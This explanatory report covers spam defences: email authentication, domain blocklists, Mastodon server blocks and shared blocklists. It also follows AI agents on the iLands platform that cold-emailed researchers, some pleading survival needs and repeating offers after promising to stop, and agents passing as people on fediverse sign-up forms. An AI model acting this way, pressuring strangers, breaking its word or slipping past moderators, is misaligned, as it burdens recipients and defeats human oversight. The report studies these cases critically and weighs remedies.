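- SPF lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server compares the connecting machine with the list. This check often fails when someone forwards a message, because the forwarding server is not on the list.
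- DKIM adds a digital signature. The sending server signs the message with a private key, and the receiving server checks the signature with a public key that the domain's owner has published. The signature survives forwarding if nobody alters the parts of the message that it covers.
- DMARC connects these checks to the address that the recipient sees. At least one of them must succeed for a domain that matches the visible one. The owner also publishes a request to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

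A spammer can register a domain, set up all three standards correctly and pass every check, so passing doesn't show that a message is welcome. But the standards make it hard for other people to send messages in the domain's name, so providers can judge the domain by its past mail.

Google and Yahoo made authentication a condition of delivery in February 2024. Google requires every sender to use SPF or DKIM, and bulk senders to use both along with DMARC. It defines bulk senders as those that send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, counting all mail from the same main domain. Their marketing messages must also have a one-click unsubscribe option, and they must honour unsubscribe requests within two days. Yahoo sets similar requirements but does not specify a volume threshold. Google asks senders to keep spam complaints below 0.1 percent and never to let them reach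 0.3 percent. Microsoft introduced comparable authentication rules for Outlook's consumer accounts in May 2025, and in November 2025 Google began rejecting more of the mail that broke its rules.

Companies that send mail for others have adopted similar limits. Zoho's marketing service announced that from 14 December 2026 it would cap domains without authentication at 5,000 emails a day (Touil, 2026, *Zoho Caps Unauthenticated Sender Domains at 5,000 Emails a Day*).

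Users can still block an address or write their own rules, but they now contribute mainly through the "report spam" button. Pressing it moves the message out of the inbox and informs platform-side oversight by giving the provider evidence about the sender. If 5,000 messages from a domain reach Gmail inboxes, fifteen complaints amount to 0.3 percent, and Google may then divert the domain's later mail from everyone's inbox. But people rarely look at messages already in the spam folder, let alone report them, so a domain that Google mostly filters out can have a low complaint rate.

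### Why email survived

In the mid-1990s, email and Usenet both carried text between servers across the internet, and both were filling with spam. In *The Internet is a semicommons*, the legal scholar James Grimmelmann (2010) attributed their different fates to where each system set its boundaries.

A semicommons combines private property with shared use. The property theorist Henry Smith, who introduced the idea, used the example of fields that people farmed privately but opened to everyone's sheep for grazing. On the internet, servers are private and the communication between them is shared. Spammers use that communication in ways that burden server owners. Grimmelmann argues that such a system can grow very large only if people can prevent this kind of abuse with little effort or expense.

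The readers of a Usenet newsgroup were scattered over thousands of servers, and each server carried thousands of groups. No administrator could clear a group of spam alone, and the group's readers had no server of their own from which to exclude anyone. Redesigning Usenet would have required wide agreement among people who valued their independence.

An email server handles mail only for its own users, which gives it what Grimmelmann calls "defensible borders". Its administrator can try a new filter without anyone's permission, and a mistake affects only mail to and from that server. Users can move to a provider with better filters, and Google used its own filter to advertise Gmail. Grimmelmann quotes Vixie's defence of blocklists, that their users were "exercising our right to refuse traffic from anyone we choose". The drawback is that email has no public space like a newsgroup, so even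 a brilliant message reaches only the people somebody sends it to.

The argument explains well why email administrators did not need anything like the cancelbots, but it explains Usenet's decline less completely. Usenet administrators also had local filters, such as Cleanfeed, which helped many sites through the 1998 moratorium. Newsgroup members could move to web forums, as Grimmelmann notes, while someone who gave up email would have lost touch with almost everybody. Email providers therefore had a strong commercial reason to keep paying for filters.

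Email operators also depend on others when deciding which mail to accept. An operator that rejects mail from every source Spamhaus lists lets Spamhaus make part of that decision. The largest providers have even more influence. If Gmail refuses mail from a small server, that server's users lose contact with a large share of the people they know, whereas Google is hardly affected if the small server refuses mail from Gmail.

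Small servers also find it harder to earn a good reputation. A new one has no history, and it may rent a network address that a spammer used before, or one next to a spammer's. If it sends 200 messages to Gmail and one recipient complains, its complaint rate is 0.5 percent. In 2022 the programmer Carlos Fenollosa announced that he was giving up the mail server he had run for 23 years because the big providers, which he called an oligopoly, kept diverting or discarding his messages. Providers can't simply trust every newcomer, because a spammer can set up thousands of small servers.

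### How iLands agents came to need money

iLands opened to the public at the end of July 2026. In a press release, PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026), the startup that owns it described a shared economy for people and AI agents. A user creates an agent in a phone app, and the agent then keeps its own memory, takes jobs, and can hire other agents. Every action costs tokens, and an agent that runs out becomes dormant, though it keeps its history and assets.

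The agents could get more tokens from their owners or earn them. Other agents' owners were poor customers because, as Codega (2026) pointed out in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*, someone who can create an agent to do a task has little reason to pay for another person's. So the agents looked for customers elsewhere. Kgomo reported in *When the Senders Are Machines* that the company's documentation described agents as able to have email addresses, research the web and contact people if they had the necessary permissions.

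The founder, Kaixin Tang, put an agent's average spending at about 230 tokens a day, or 23 cents. At that rate, a new agent's starting balance lasts between 13 and 43 days. A single $25 commission would pay for more than 100 days, so an agent that sent five emails a day could break even if about one recipient in 540 accepted. This helps explain why the agents continued when almost everyone ignored them.

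The number of agents was also growing. Tang had reported about 27,000 early in September. On 16 September the company's site showed more than 70,000 active agents, according to *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security site. By late October there were about 77,500. iLands counts agents in a low-power mode as active, and none of these figures shows how many agents sent email.

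### The emails of August and September

On 31 August the software company DB Pro published two emails from AI agents, one of them hosted by iLands. DB Pro's founder had mentioned its product in a discussion with more than a thousand comments, and the agents had found his comment, read the company's website and looked up his email address. The iLands agent's email named several competing products and offered a research brief.

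Kgomo, a software developer, received a similar message on 8 September. An agent called Christopher argued that Kgomo's publishing tool was competing with Ghost, another self-hosted program, rather than with the newsletter service Substack. It offered to send a short memo within 72 hours, disclosed that it was an AI, and added that "no is a complete answer". Kgomo found the email harder to dismiss than an ordinary advertisement because he had to think about an argument concerning his own work. If many senders wrote that well, he would not have time to consider all their emails.

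Other recipients got far more messages. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) reported more than a dozen in three days, mostly offering research for about $25. The philosopher Jeff Sebo told Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, that he began noticing them on 9 September and estimated he had received about 40 in a week. Some arrived within half an hour of each other. Nearly all began by mentioning his research on AI consciousness, sentience and welfare. A few contained only questions, but most were requests for a donation or paid work.

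The agents often described their shortage of tokens as a threat to their survival. One called Yun told the magazine Futurism that it had earned nothing in 26 days and that looking for work was "a survival mechanic for me". Tangermann (2026) reported in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that its profile picture seemed to show a child. Such an appeal puts pressure on the reader but doesn't show that the agent experiences anything. An agent that ran out of tokens went dormant, and its owner could pay to restart it.

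Some agents did respect rules they found. Yun had skipped an outlet that refused AI-written submissions. Another agent, Valdris, was selling a Dungeons & Dragons adventure and kept a public log. Codega found that Valdris had emailed the site Rascal News on 11 September, then decided the next day not to email another site after reading its rules against AI-generated work. On 16 September someone at Rascal refused the offer, and Valdris logged the refusal. But a refusal in one agent's memory does not stop the company's other agents from writing. Antipov also reports that some agents promised not to write again without a reply, then repeated their offers.

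### The founder's statement

Tang apologized to Sebo on X. He wrote that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails", but that the burden on recipients was just as real. *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source* (favour_ilands, 2026), an article by an iLands agent, quotes another reply in which Tang wrote that "agent autonomy is no excuse for burdening someone else's inbox".

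The statement is plausible, since the agents all needed money and well-known writers on AI are obvious people to approach. But only the company has the instructions and logs that could confirm it. A recipient can't tell from an email's text whether a person requested or reviewed it. Even if the statement is true, individual owners may have told their agents to find customers. Codega thought Valdris's owner had probably told the agent to make and market the adventure.

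PawLogic had designed the conditions that produced the emails, even if nobody ordered them. It charged agents for every action and let them write to strangers. By October it also ran a programme called First Paycheck that recorded outside income, and it used its home page to celebrate agents that had written to the philosophers Henry Shevlin and Toby Ord. The same page described a songwriting agent called Rob that had chosen a public shop over unsolicited messages, so agents could look for work without cold emailing.

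### Which filter could have caught them

Filters that look for copies would have missed most of the messages, because each was new. Graham's method would have had trouble too, because an agent that mentions the recipient's work uses words that are common in his wanted mail. To illustrate with invented scores, a pitch to Sebo might contain "offer" (0.8), "research" (0.4), and "consciousness" and "sentience" (0.1 each). The two products are 0.0032 and 0.0972, so the pitch would score about 0.03 and reach his inbox.

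The filter can recover if Sebo marks several of these messages as spam. Christopher's email ended with a line naming iLands, and the messages to Tedium all came from the domain iLands.app. If neither the company's name nor its domain appears in Sebo's wanted mail, each scores 0.99, and a filter that counts both scores the same pitch above 0.99. A rule blocking the domain would work even sooner.

A limit on each sender would have achieved little, because forty agents can each send Sebo one email in a week without any of them sending very much. Google's bulk-sender threshold avoids this problem because it applies to the whole domain. With 70,000 agents, iLands would have crossed it if one agent in fourteen had written to one Gmail user a day. Its marketing messages would then have needed a one-click unsubscribe option, which the early emails lacked. There is no public information on whether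 iLands ever sent that many emails.

Domain blocklists could have stopped the messages before they reached anyone, but the lists might have been slow to react because an agent that researches a named person will seldom write to a spam trap, although it could find one planted on a web page. The definition of spam is also a problem. Kgomo notes that Spamhaus defines spam by consent and bulk, however useful the content sounds. Spamhaus describes bulk mail as messages with substantively identical content, much as the Usenet cancellers did. Thousands of different pitches for different services fit that description poorly, even if they come from one company and have the same purpose.

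A provider could also have checked whether many senders at one domain were writing to the same person. Forty in a week is unusual, but it also happens to anyone who works with a large company. A better sign would be that the recipient had never replied to any of them. Each provider can see this pattern only for its own users, while iLands could see everyone its agents had contacted.

Blocking the whole domain would have been effective, but it would also have kept the messages from people who wanted them, such as Shevlin, who had hired one of the agents. Sending the messages to the spam folder is less drastic, because he could look there and mark that agent's mail as wanted.

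Blocking a domain also works only if the agents share it and disclose their origin. In late August an agent called Kudzu, which said it was running on somebody's laptop, emailed the news site 404 Media. Koebler (2026) reports in *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* that Kudzu's owner had spent $147.17 on computing and that the agent had earned nothing. Agents in the AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, had earlier sent unsolicited thank-you notes, one of which annoyed its recipient so much that the programmer Simon Willison investigated. A rule against iLands.app would have stopped none of these emails. If an agent uses an ordinary Gmail account, no provider can block the domain without also blocking everyone else who uses Gmail.

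Gmail limits how much each account can send, which restrains such agents a little. AgentMail, a company that sells inboxes for agents, gives those limits as one reason for its service. A host like this would do better to give each customer a separate subdomain than to put them all under one domain, where careful customers would suffer for careless ones. When a service gives out free subdomains, Abusix blocklists only the abused one.

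### The remedies

Tang announced that iLands had added an unsubscribe option and was still reviewing three other operator-side measures: preventing several agents from contacting the same person, limiting how often agents send email, and making them stop when asked.

The unsubscribe link had appeared by 14 September. Koebler confirmed that it let people refuse either an individual email or all email from iLands. Refusing all email is much better than blocking agents one at a time, because one click should cover all 70,000. But each recipient has to receive at least one message first and then trust a link from an unknown sender, and would have to do so again for every other company that hosted agents. The link was also hardly a concession, because the American CAN-SPAM Act has required a way to opt out of commercial emails since 2004, even when a company sends them singly.

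Preventing duplicate contacts would have helped Sebo most. The company's server would keep a list of everyone its agents had written to, and refuse to send a message if another agent had recently contacted the same person. Sebo would have received one message instead of forty. But the company would have to decide which agent gets to write. If another agent had sent Shevlin a poor pitch first, Pip could not have made the offer that he accepted. The company could make agents compete for the slot or let people say what kinds of offers they want, but both are more complicated than a list.

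The effect of a rate limit depends on what the company counts. One email per agent per day still allows 70,000 emails a day, all of which could go to the same few journalists. A limit on total emails would protect the network as a whole, while a limit per recipient would protect the people agents are most likely to contact. iLands could also charge postage for each email, which other networks collect in the form of computing work. Agents already paid for computing with iLands tokens, but not for recipients' time.

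A stop-contact control would turn Rascal's refusal into a rule for every agent. People refuse in many ways, so the software would have to recognize "please don't write again" as well as a click on a link. A language model can do this fairly well, and if it mistakes another reply for a refusal, the agent loses only one possible customer. Kgomo observes that a polite promise to accept no for an answer proves little until someone checks whether the messages stop.

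Existing technology was enough for these controls. Nylas' *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* (2026) describes rules that the email company had introduced in April 2026 for mail sent by its customers' agents. A customer can forbid an agent to write to a particular domain, or to anyone outside an approved list, and the service rejects forbidden messages before they are sent. According to PawLogic's press release, iLands had limited how many tokens agents could transfer in a day, so it was able to impose a limit on the whole network.

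### The results by December

Koebler (2026), in *Viral AI Agents Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are*, reported that he was still receiving several messages a day in December and had collected hundreds. He had deliberately not unsubscribed, so his experience tests only the measures that should work without any action by the recipient, not the unsubscribe link. If iLands had introduced a limit per recipient, it was too loose to protect him. Comparable counts from Sebo or other early recipients would show whether the problem had eased for people who did opt out.

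Many of the new pitches were about failure. One agent asked $600 for a report on working for 78 days and earning nothing, and another asked $300 to describe how it had failed to open accounts on Reddit, Bluesky and Mastodon. A few agents had found customers. iLands listed jobs worth $25, $100 and $105, but such jobs were rare among more than 77,000 agents.

No mailbox provider or blocklist appears to have publicly announced action against iLands.app, and the evidence that any of them acted is indirect. Agents told Koebler that most spam filters stopped them, and Yun had mentioned that one outlet "bounced" its message. An agent can detect a bounce because the receiving server sends back an error. It usually gets no notice when a provider moves a message to the spam folder, so its claim about filtering may be a guess based on the lack of replies. Providers rarely explain such decisions, partly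 because an explanation would help spammers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the agents' email the filters stopped, or how much wanted mail they stopped with it.

The company's response to Koebler also showed how closely it could manage individual agents. After he asked for comment, Tang looked up the platform's interactions with him and revived agents that had run out of money, without waiting for their owners to pay. A spokesperson then questioned the agents that had written to him about their experiences. The company could evidently identify every agent that had emailed a particular person, and it would need the same information to stop another agent from emailing that person.

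## Mastodon and the fediverse: server blocks and shared blocklists

Posts on the fediverse are mostly public, as Usenet articles were, but each server stores and filters messages for its own users, as an email server does. Volunteers do most of the moderating. When abuse or spam arrives from another server, an administrator can block the accounts one by one or block the whole server, and many administrators import lists of servers that others have blocked. Blocking a whole server worked well against a far-right network in 2019. It was less suited to the spam of 2023 and 2024, which came through servers that ordinary people used or that their owners had abandoned.

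### How servers exchange posts

The German developer Eugen Rochko created Mastodon in 2016. Its servers communicate through ActivityPub, a protocol that the World Wide Web Consortium recommended as a standard in January 2018. Other programs use it too, so a Mastodon user can follow a channel on the video service PeerTube.

Suppose Ana, on server A, wants to follow Ben, on server B. Server A sends server B a follow request. Once Ben accepts, which most accounts do automatically, server B sends a copy of each of his new posts to server A and to every other server where he has followers. Server A stores its copy and shows it to Ana. Server B also delivers a post to anyone Ben mentions in it, even a stranger, and spammers rely on this.

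Administrators control only the copies on their own servers. If server A's moderators delete Ben's post, it disappears for their users and stays up everywhere else. They can complain to server B's administrators but have little ability to make them act, as Roth and Lai (2024) point out in *Securing Federated Platforms*. In *Moderating the Fediverse*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein sees an advantage in this, because each community can set its own standards and nobody can ban a person from the entire network.

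### What users and administrators can block

A Mastodon user can hide posts that contain chosen words, and can mute or block an account. People cannot tell that they have been muted. Blocking someone also removes them as a follower and prevents them from following again. Users can also block a whole domain, but according to Fedi.Tips' *Blocking and Muting Servers on Mastodon*, people on the blocked server may still be able to see and answer the user's new posts. Only an administrator can cut a server off completely.

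Administrators mainly act against other servers by limiting or suspending them. Limiting a server hides its posts from everyone except people who already follow the accounts there. Suspending it stops communication, which is what people usually mean by defederation. A milder option, rejecting media, blocks only images and other files.

| Action | Who takes it | Whose view changes | Existing follows |
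|---|---|---|---|
| Mute an account | User | That user's | Kept |
| Block an account | User | That user's and the blocked person's | Removed in both directions |
| Block a domain | User | Mainly that user's | The user's follows and followers there removed |
| Limit a server | Administrator | Everyone's on the administrator's server | Kept, but new followers need approval |
| Suspend a server | Administrator | Everyone's on both servers | All removed permanently |

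Administrators also decide who may join. They can leave registration open, approve each application or accept nobody. Even with open registration, the software makes new users confirm an email address and limits sign-ups from each IP address, though according to Mastodon's documentation, dedicated spammers will get past this. The strictest setting, Limited Federation Mode, blocks every server the administrator has not approved. It would stop spam from unknown servers, but it would also block every message from new servers that nobody has vetted yet.

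### What a suspension does to follows

When an administrator suspends another server, Mastodon deletes every follow between the two servers' accounts, in both directions. Lifting the suspension, even on the same day, does not restore them. Since 2024, Mastodon has notified users on the suspending server and let them retrieve a list of the follows and followers they lost. Once the suspension ends, they can use the list to follow people again, but their lost followers have to choose to come back. The suspending server also deletes the posts and media it had stored from the suspended server and keeps only the usernames. The suspension automatically covers the suspended server's subdomains.

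By default, people on a suspended server can still view posts from the server that suspended it. The administrator has to turn on a separate setting to prevent this.

In May 2023, large amounts of spam were coming from mastodon.social, the largest Mastodon server. At least two servers suspended it without realizing that their users would lose all their follows there, according to *Spam Comes To The Fediverse*, by the administrator of the server Sunny Garden. Limiting mastodon.social would have been enough against that spam, and the servers could have lifted the limit later without lasting damage.

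A person whose server suspends her account can appeal within 20 days, and the server keeps her data for 30 days. Mastodon's documentation describes no such appeal for people who lose follows because another server's administrator suspended their server.

### How administrators isolated Gab

In 2019 Gab, a social network popular with the far right, switched to a version of Mastodon's software. Apple and Google had banned its app, and Gab hoped to reach phone users through Mastodon apps. Rochko had no power to expel it, but the administrators of the most popular servers each refused to exchange posts with it, much as Usenet sites had done in the passive form of the Usenet Death Penalty. Rozenshtein, relying on a post on Gab, reports that more than 99 percent of Gab's users ended up interacting only with each other. Gab then disconnected from the servers that still accepted it.

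Gab was an easy target for this method because it had a recognizable domain and administrators objected to the network as a whole. One decision on each server dealt with all of Gab's users. New servers set up for harassment are harder to keep up with. One of Gehl's interviewees in *Fediverse Blocklists* said that trolls could buy a cheap domain, install the software and be posting racist abuse within about twenty minutes. Users began warning each other by posting the names of such servers under the hashtag #fediblock, which Marcia X and Ginger, two feminists on the fediverse, had created.

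### Volunteers after the Twitter migration

Mastodon had no more than 300,000 monthly active users until Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Two months later it had 2.5 million. For *Labour pains*, Spencer-Smith and Tomaz (2025) interviewed administrators and moderators from seven servers that had grown suddenly, along with a representative of IFTAS. The smallest server grew from 88 registered users to 299 in a year, and Mastodon.world grew from 121 to nearly 179,000.

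At mastodon.uno, the largest Italian server, press coverage brought in 10,000 people in two days. The server doubled its moderating team from five to ten, and its administrator found volunteers easily because the role carried some prestige. But at the peak, new users were publishing ten messages a second, so each moderator would have had to check one message every second, day and night, to review them all. The moderators left rule-breaking messages up for two to three months.

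Other servers slowed new sign-ups. Mastodon.uy, in Uruguay, began requiring approval for each application. Colorid.es, a server for LGBTQ Portuguese speakers, accepted twenty people a day at normal speed and then waited half an hour before each further approval. Mastodon.world closed its registrations several times. These limits inconvenienced newcomers but kept the number of accounts closer to what a few volunteers could supervise.

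Moderation work did not always shrink when users left. Mastodon's active users fell to 1.4 million by the end of January 2023, but the server mastodon.world later faced the same workload with fewer moderators. Its administrator said that a spam report took a couple of clicks, while a report about the war in Gaza required reading a whole discussion. At Openbiblio.social, a server for German-speaking library workers, the number of sanctions never rose much, partly because many users knew each other offline.

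Spencer-Smith and Tomaz chose only servers that had grown, and mostly spoke to one person at each, so their interviews can't show how common these difficulties were or how many servers gave up. They found no change in defederation. Moderators usually considered it after users complained, and often preferred a narrower response. When Holocaust deniers harassed the Auschwitz Museum's account on mastodon.world, the moderators blocked them individually, which worked because the museum reported them quickly and the moderators responded quickly.

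### The spam wave of May 2023

On 4 May 2023, people on several large servers began receiving private messages that promised credit at a cryptocurrency trading site. The spammer's software opened accounts, followed popular users and wrote to those users' followers. Renaud Chaput, a programmer who worked on mastodon.social, told Krebs on Security (2023) that the accounts came from more than 1,500 network addresses at 400 providers. Limiting sign-ups from each address could therefore do little to stop the spam.

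At one point, sign-ups at mastodon.social rose from about three a minute to 900 a minute. If each application took a moderator one minute to judge, keeping up would have required 900 moderators working at once. Chaput briefly closed registration on mastodon.social and its sister server mastodon.online. Somebody then flooded both with 200,000 to 400,000 requests a second for three hours, switching methods whenever the defenders blocked one. The spam died down after mastodon.social added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for software.

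The software's author, who used the name Quotpw, claimed to have earned more than $2,000 from roughly 100,000 messages, or about two cents each. He had also published the program, so other people could use it.

Moderators could not see the private messages unless a recipient reported them. A recipient could forward the report to the spammer's server, where an administrator could close the account for everyone. Users could also refuse all private messages from people they did not follow, but that setting discarded genuine messages too, and the senders never learned that their messages had not been received.

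Administrators of other servers had to choose between blocking each spam account as it appeared and acting against all of mastodon.social. In February 2024 that server had more than 1.8 million registered users, about a fifth of Mastodon's total. A small server that suspended it would have hurt its own users far more than mastodon.social.

### The abandoned servers of February 2024

Chaput had worried in 2023 that spammers would move on to servers with fewer staff. In February 2024 attackers did so, opening accounts on small servers with open registration, including some their owners had abandoned. Rochko urged administrators to approve new users individually and block disposable email addresses, according to TechRadar's *Mastodon is being hit with an increasing number of spam attacks*. Mastodon's developers also turned off open registration by default on new servers and added a warning for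 administrators who left it open.

Neither step could fix a server that nobody was looking after. An absent administrator doesn't read advice, install updates or answer forwarded reports. But the server's software keeps delivering whatever its accounts post, and the administrators of other servers have to deal with the results.

Suppose a spammer opens 1,000 accounts on an abandoned server and uses each one to message people on the same 300 other servers. The administrators of those servers would make 300,000 decisions in total if they each blocked every account individually, but only 300 if they each blocked the whole server. An attentive administrator at the source could have spared them this work by closing registration once.

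Blocking an abandoned server does little harm to people on other servers, because few of them have friends there. A small server with a hundred real users and a careless administrator is a harder case, since those users lose connections because of accounts they did not create and could not remove. The threat of a block may persuade the administrator to take more care, but only if someone is still running the server.

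Server blocks would work poorly against AI agents whose accounts are spread over many well-run servers, because the blocks, like a Usenet Death Penalty, would mostly cut off other users.

### How shared blocklists choose servers

Mastodon lets administrators download a file of servers that others have blocked, review it and import the entries they want. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, examined 1,807 servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 published a list of the servers they blocked, and 169 of those gave reasons. Among servers with at least 1,000 active users, 45 percent published a list, compared with 14 percent of those with fewer than 25. Spam was the most common reason, cited by 118 of the 169 servers, followed by harassment or trolling (85) and bots (80). These figures cover only what administrators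 publish, so they don't measure how many servers block others privately.

Zhang and colleagues also compared five lists that many servers shared. Their makers used different tests:

- Seirdy's Tier-0 included a server if it appeared on at least 15 of 27 source lists, though its author could override the count.
- FediNuke selected the most severe and notorious cases from Tier-0.
- CARIAD, a list from IFTAS, required agreement among 51 percent of its sources and a manual review.
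- IFTAS also published a shorter list, called Do Not Interact, of servers it recommended cutting off.
- Garden Fence combined the blocks of Sunny Garden with those of other servers that it did not name.

Counting votes makes a blocklist less dependent on one person's judgement, but only if the sources decide separately. If one administrator blocks a server and fourteen others copy her list, the server gets fifteen votes from one decision. The sources for Tier-0 and Garden Fence were private, so outsiders could not check for copying. One moderator whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted records to show whether a block "was inherited", which would help identify copied votes.

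The interviews covered twelve people, eleven of them moderators, in seven countries. Some preferred to wait for complaints, because they valued contact with many kinds of people and feared that hostile groups could get minorities blocked through mass reporting. Others blocked servers in advance. One had learned that if she left a hostile server alone, its users would harass hers a few months later and she would have to block it anyway. A moderator with little time relied on a tool that updated blocks automatically.

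A third view was that nobody should cut off a whole community based on a stranger's moral judgement. But one participant who preferred to review each case would still have considered importing a list if neo-Nazi servers appeared faster than he could examine them. Many participants moved between these approaches, and twelve interviews are too few to show which is most common. They do suggest that administrators are most willing to rely on other people's blocklists when they are too short of time to check them.

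Two participants wanted to block big servers such as mastodon.social, which they considered poorly moderated, but hesitated because their users would lose so many connections. If the sources for a shared blocklist hesitate for the same reason, a list based on their votes will tend to include badly run small servers more readily than badly run large ones.

### Users who lose contact through no fault of their own

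Supporters of defederation answer that people can move to another server. Mastodon transfers a user's followers to the new account automatically, though not her old posts. This is a reasonable answer for someone who can move before her server is suspended, but a poor one afterward, because the follows removed by the suspension can't be transferred. She can still move to a server in good standing, but has to rebuild those connections.

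One participant in the study by Zhang and colleagues considered mistaken blocks fairly harmless because somebody would notice and ask about them. The participant thought the loss would be temporary, while a failure to block could expose people to harassment. The loss is often temporary when a server is limited. A suspension may also be easy to lift, but lifting it doesn't restore people's old follows and followers.

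Administrators can reduce the harm by limiting a server first, contacting its administrator, and suspending it only if the problem continues or comes from the people who run the server. Mastodon's *Moderation Decisions and Appeals*, which covers mastodon.social and mastodon.online, gives an example of when those servers may defederate from another: a pattern of harmful behaviour where the other server itself is the source of the problem. This protects users of an otherwise decent server from punishment for a few bad accounts. But moderators then have to keep blocking those accounts individually, which is difficult during a flood of spam.

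### Whether blocking divides the network

Another objection is that thousands of separate blocks could split the fediverse into groups that never hear from each other. Rozenshtein accepts that this might happen but replies that closed platforms can also keep people who differ apart, and that fediverse users can still look for information outside their own servers.

In *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion*, Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues (2026) studied 5,413 Mastodon servers. They combined one snapshot of the follows between servers with daily records of blocks from August 2023 to July 2024. About 932 servers blocked another at some point, and 4,848 were blocked. On average, 98.6 percent of the relationships between pairs of servers stayed the same from one day to the next. The share of active links that were blocks fell from about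 16 percent to about 10 percent during the year.

"Robustness" in the title means this stability, not an ability to withstand attacks. Some of the stability came from the method, which used a single snapshot of follows and so could not show any change in them. But the overall distribution of blocks, analyzed separately, also remained stable even though the servers issuing and receiving them kept changing.

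They then simulated how a piece of news might spread within and between two groups of servers. The first group contained servers that blocked others, even if they were also blocked themselves. The second contained servers that were mostly targets of blocks. Within a group, a server that had the news passed it to each neighbour with a set probability. News crossed between groups only if more than a certain share of the receiving server's neighbours already had it.

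With the probability set to 1, news that began among the blocking servers reached about 96 percent of them, while news that began among the blocked servers reached about 80 percent of that group. As the researchers raised the threshold for crossing, news stopped passing from the blocked group to the blocking group before it stopped passing the other way.

Another simulation replaced every block with an open connection. News spread further and the groups became less separate, but the pattern of follows still kept them partly apart. This probably overstates the effect of removing blocks, since people on two servers do not start following each other just because they can. Some of the separation also comes from the model's assumption that news spreads less easily between groups than within them. The simulations show how blocks could restrict the spread of news, but they do not measure how much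 real news anyone missed.

An earlier study by Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw examined actual defederations. According to a summary by Arregui-García and colleagues, blocking reduced activity on the targeted servers but did not significantly change how toxic their posts were. Defederation may therefore protect users of the server that imposes it without improving behaviour on the blocked server.

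### Making list makers answerable

A list maker can affect people on hundreds of servers without running any of them. Gehl, who administers a fediverse server, identifies three weaknesses of blocklists: they don't include the reasons for their entries, they put every server either on or off the list, and they can keep growing as people copy them.

He interviewed the makers of several lists about their remedies. IFTAS and The Bad Space, a directory of servers that several communities consider harmful, published their criteria. IFTAS also discussed possible biases in its sources, though disclosing them does not remove them. One participant interviewed by Zhang and colleagues complained that CARIAD drew on the most-used servers and so reflected the priorities of the white men who mostly ran them, leaving out threats to Black, Asian and trans users.

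The Bad Space dealt with the on-or-off problem by rating each server by how many of the project's ten sources blocked it. An administrator could block only the servers that nearly all the sources rejected, or set a lower cut-off and block many more. But she still had to use a single cut-off for very different offences, and the number of blocks was a poor measure of their severity.

The makers of the blocklists also offered appeals. At The Bad Space, an appeal involved an interview with the listed server's administrator and a vote. Oliphant, who made one of the earliest shared lists, expected administrators of listed servers to make amends with the servers that had blocked them. If eight of ten sources had blocked a server and one relented, the count would fall to seven and the server could move to a less severe list. He said few administrators tried, and he took this as a sign of their attitude,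 but some may not have known which sources had blocked them or may have thought the effort wasn't worthwhile.

A successful appeal does not help much if other administrators keep using an old copy of the list. IFTAS therefore worked on a service that would withdraw blocks automatically from subscribers' servers. IFTAS's founder, Jaz-Michael King, called blocklists "a terrible tool" and told people who disliked its list not to use it. But that choice belongs to administrators, so a user who objects to the list has to persuade their administrator to stop using it or move to another server.

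PeerTube adopted subscriptions in version 8.3, released on 15 September 2026. Framasoft's *PeerTube 8.3 is out!* (2026) presents shared mute lists as a way for servers with similar rules to divide tedious moderation work. Hof (2026), in *Fediverse News*, reports that administrators can subscribe to both blocklists and keyword lists. A subscription can pass on corrections as well as new entries if the maintainer keeps the list up to date. Keywords could also catch a product name or web address that many accounts on different servers promote, even if an AI agent rewrites the text around it. But a maintainer who adds a word that is too common would create false matches on every subscribing server.

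## AI agents signing up on fediverse servers, 2025–2026

Server blocks and shared blocklists deal with accounts on other people's servers. In 2025 and 2026, fediverse administrators also found AI agents applying to join their own servers. Some disclosed that they were AI, and appealed or apologized when they conflicted with a server's rules. Others seem to have passed as people. Most of the evidence comes from administrators' posts, each describing what one person saw on one server, usually without logs that anyone else could check.

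### An application form that software could answer

Kyle Kingsbury (aphyr) helps run a small Mastodon server for queer leather enthusiasts. Its moderators began asking applicants about their connection to that community because many people had been joining without noticing what the server was for. The answers also showed that applicants could read instructions, which helped when moderators later had to explain a rule. The question kept out nearly all spammers too, probably because their programs sent every server the same text, which didn't answer it.

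The application that fooled aphyr in 2025 had suitable content. He suspected that a market research company or its subcontractor was using a language model to study each server before applying, which he pointed out was beyond the language software of seven years earlier. The year before, he had discussed the danger with Erin Kissane, who was researching fediverse governance. Both feared that language models would make such campaigns cheap enough to aim at small servers.

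If he admits a spammer, he can delete the account after its first advertisement, but he may never find out that he has refused a real person. He wrote that he had neither the time nor the emotional energy to screen out regular attacks, knowing that a wrong decision "costs a real human being their connection to a niche community" (reposted in Willison, 2025).

### Agents on public timelines

By March 2026 agents were posting openly. A moderator of the server wandering.shop, who posts as proprietor (2026), described two kinds of AI accounts that had appeared within a few days. Spammers were using AI-hosting services to set up servers and fill them with fairly crude spambots. Other people, who did not necessarily mean any harm, had given agents their own accounts, and the agents were joining conversations uninvited. The moderator thought users could block an agent that merely appeared on the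 public timeline. But with one or two exceptions, even the agents labelled as automated were behaving like spammers, and the moderator wanted users to report them.

That same month, Andy, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude model, wrote in *What Happened When mastodon.social Suspended My AI Agent Account* that it had registered on a dozen Mastodon servers while looking for a home on the fediverse. The largest, mastodon.social, suspended it on the ground that the server "does not host generative AI accounts", although Andy had marked its account as a bot. Andy's list of servers does not support its conclusion that most of the others were fine with its presence. Only on toot.wales had it confirmed that it could post. It had not managed to confirm its email address on three others and could not log in to three more, so the administrators of those six servers may never have considered whether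 they wanted it.

The moderators at mastodon.social had cited a post in which Andy told another user about its memory files and its operator, so Andy thought its honesty had led to the suspension. If so, the rule put candid agents at a disadvantage, since an agent that kept quiet might have lasted longer. Andy still advised people building agents to be open and to start with smaller, more permissive servers, which are also likely to have the fewest moderators.

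### More applications, stricter judgements

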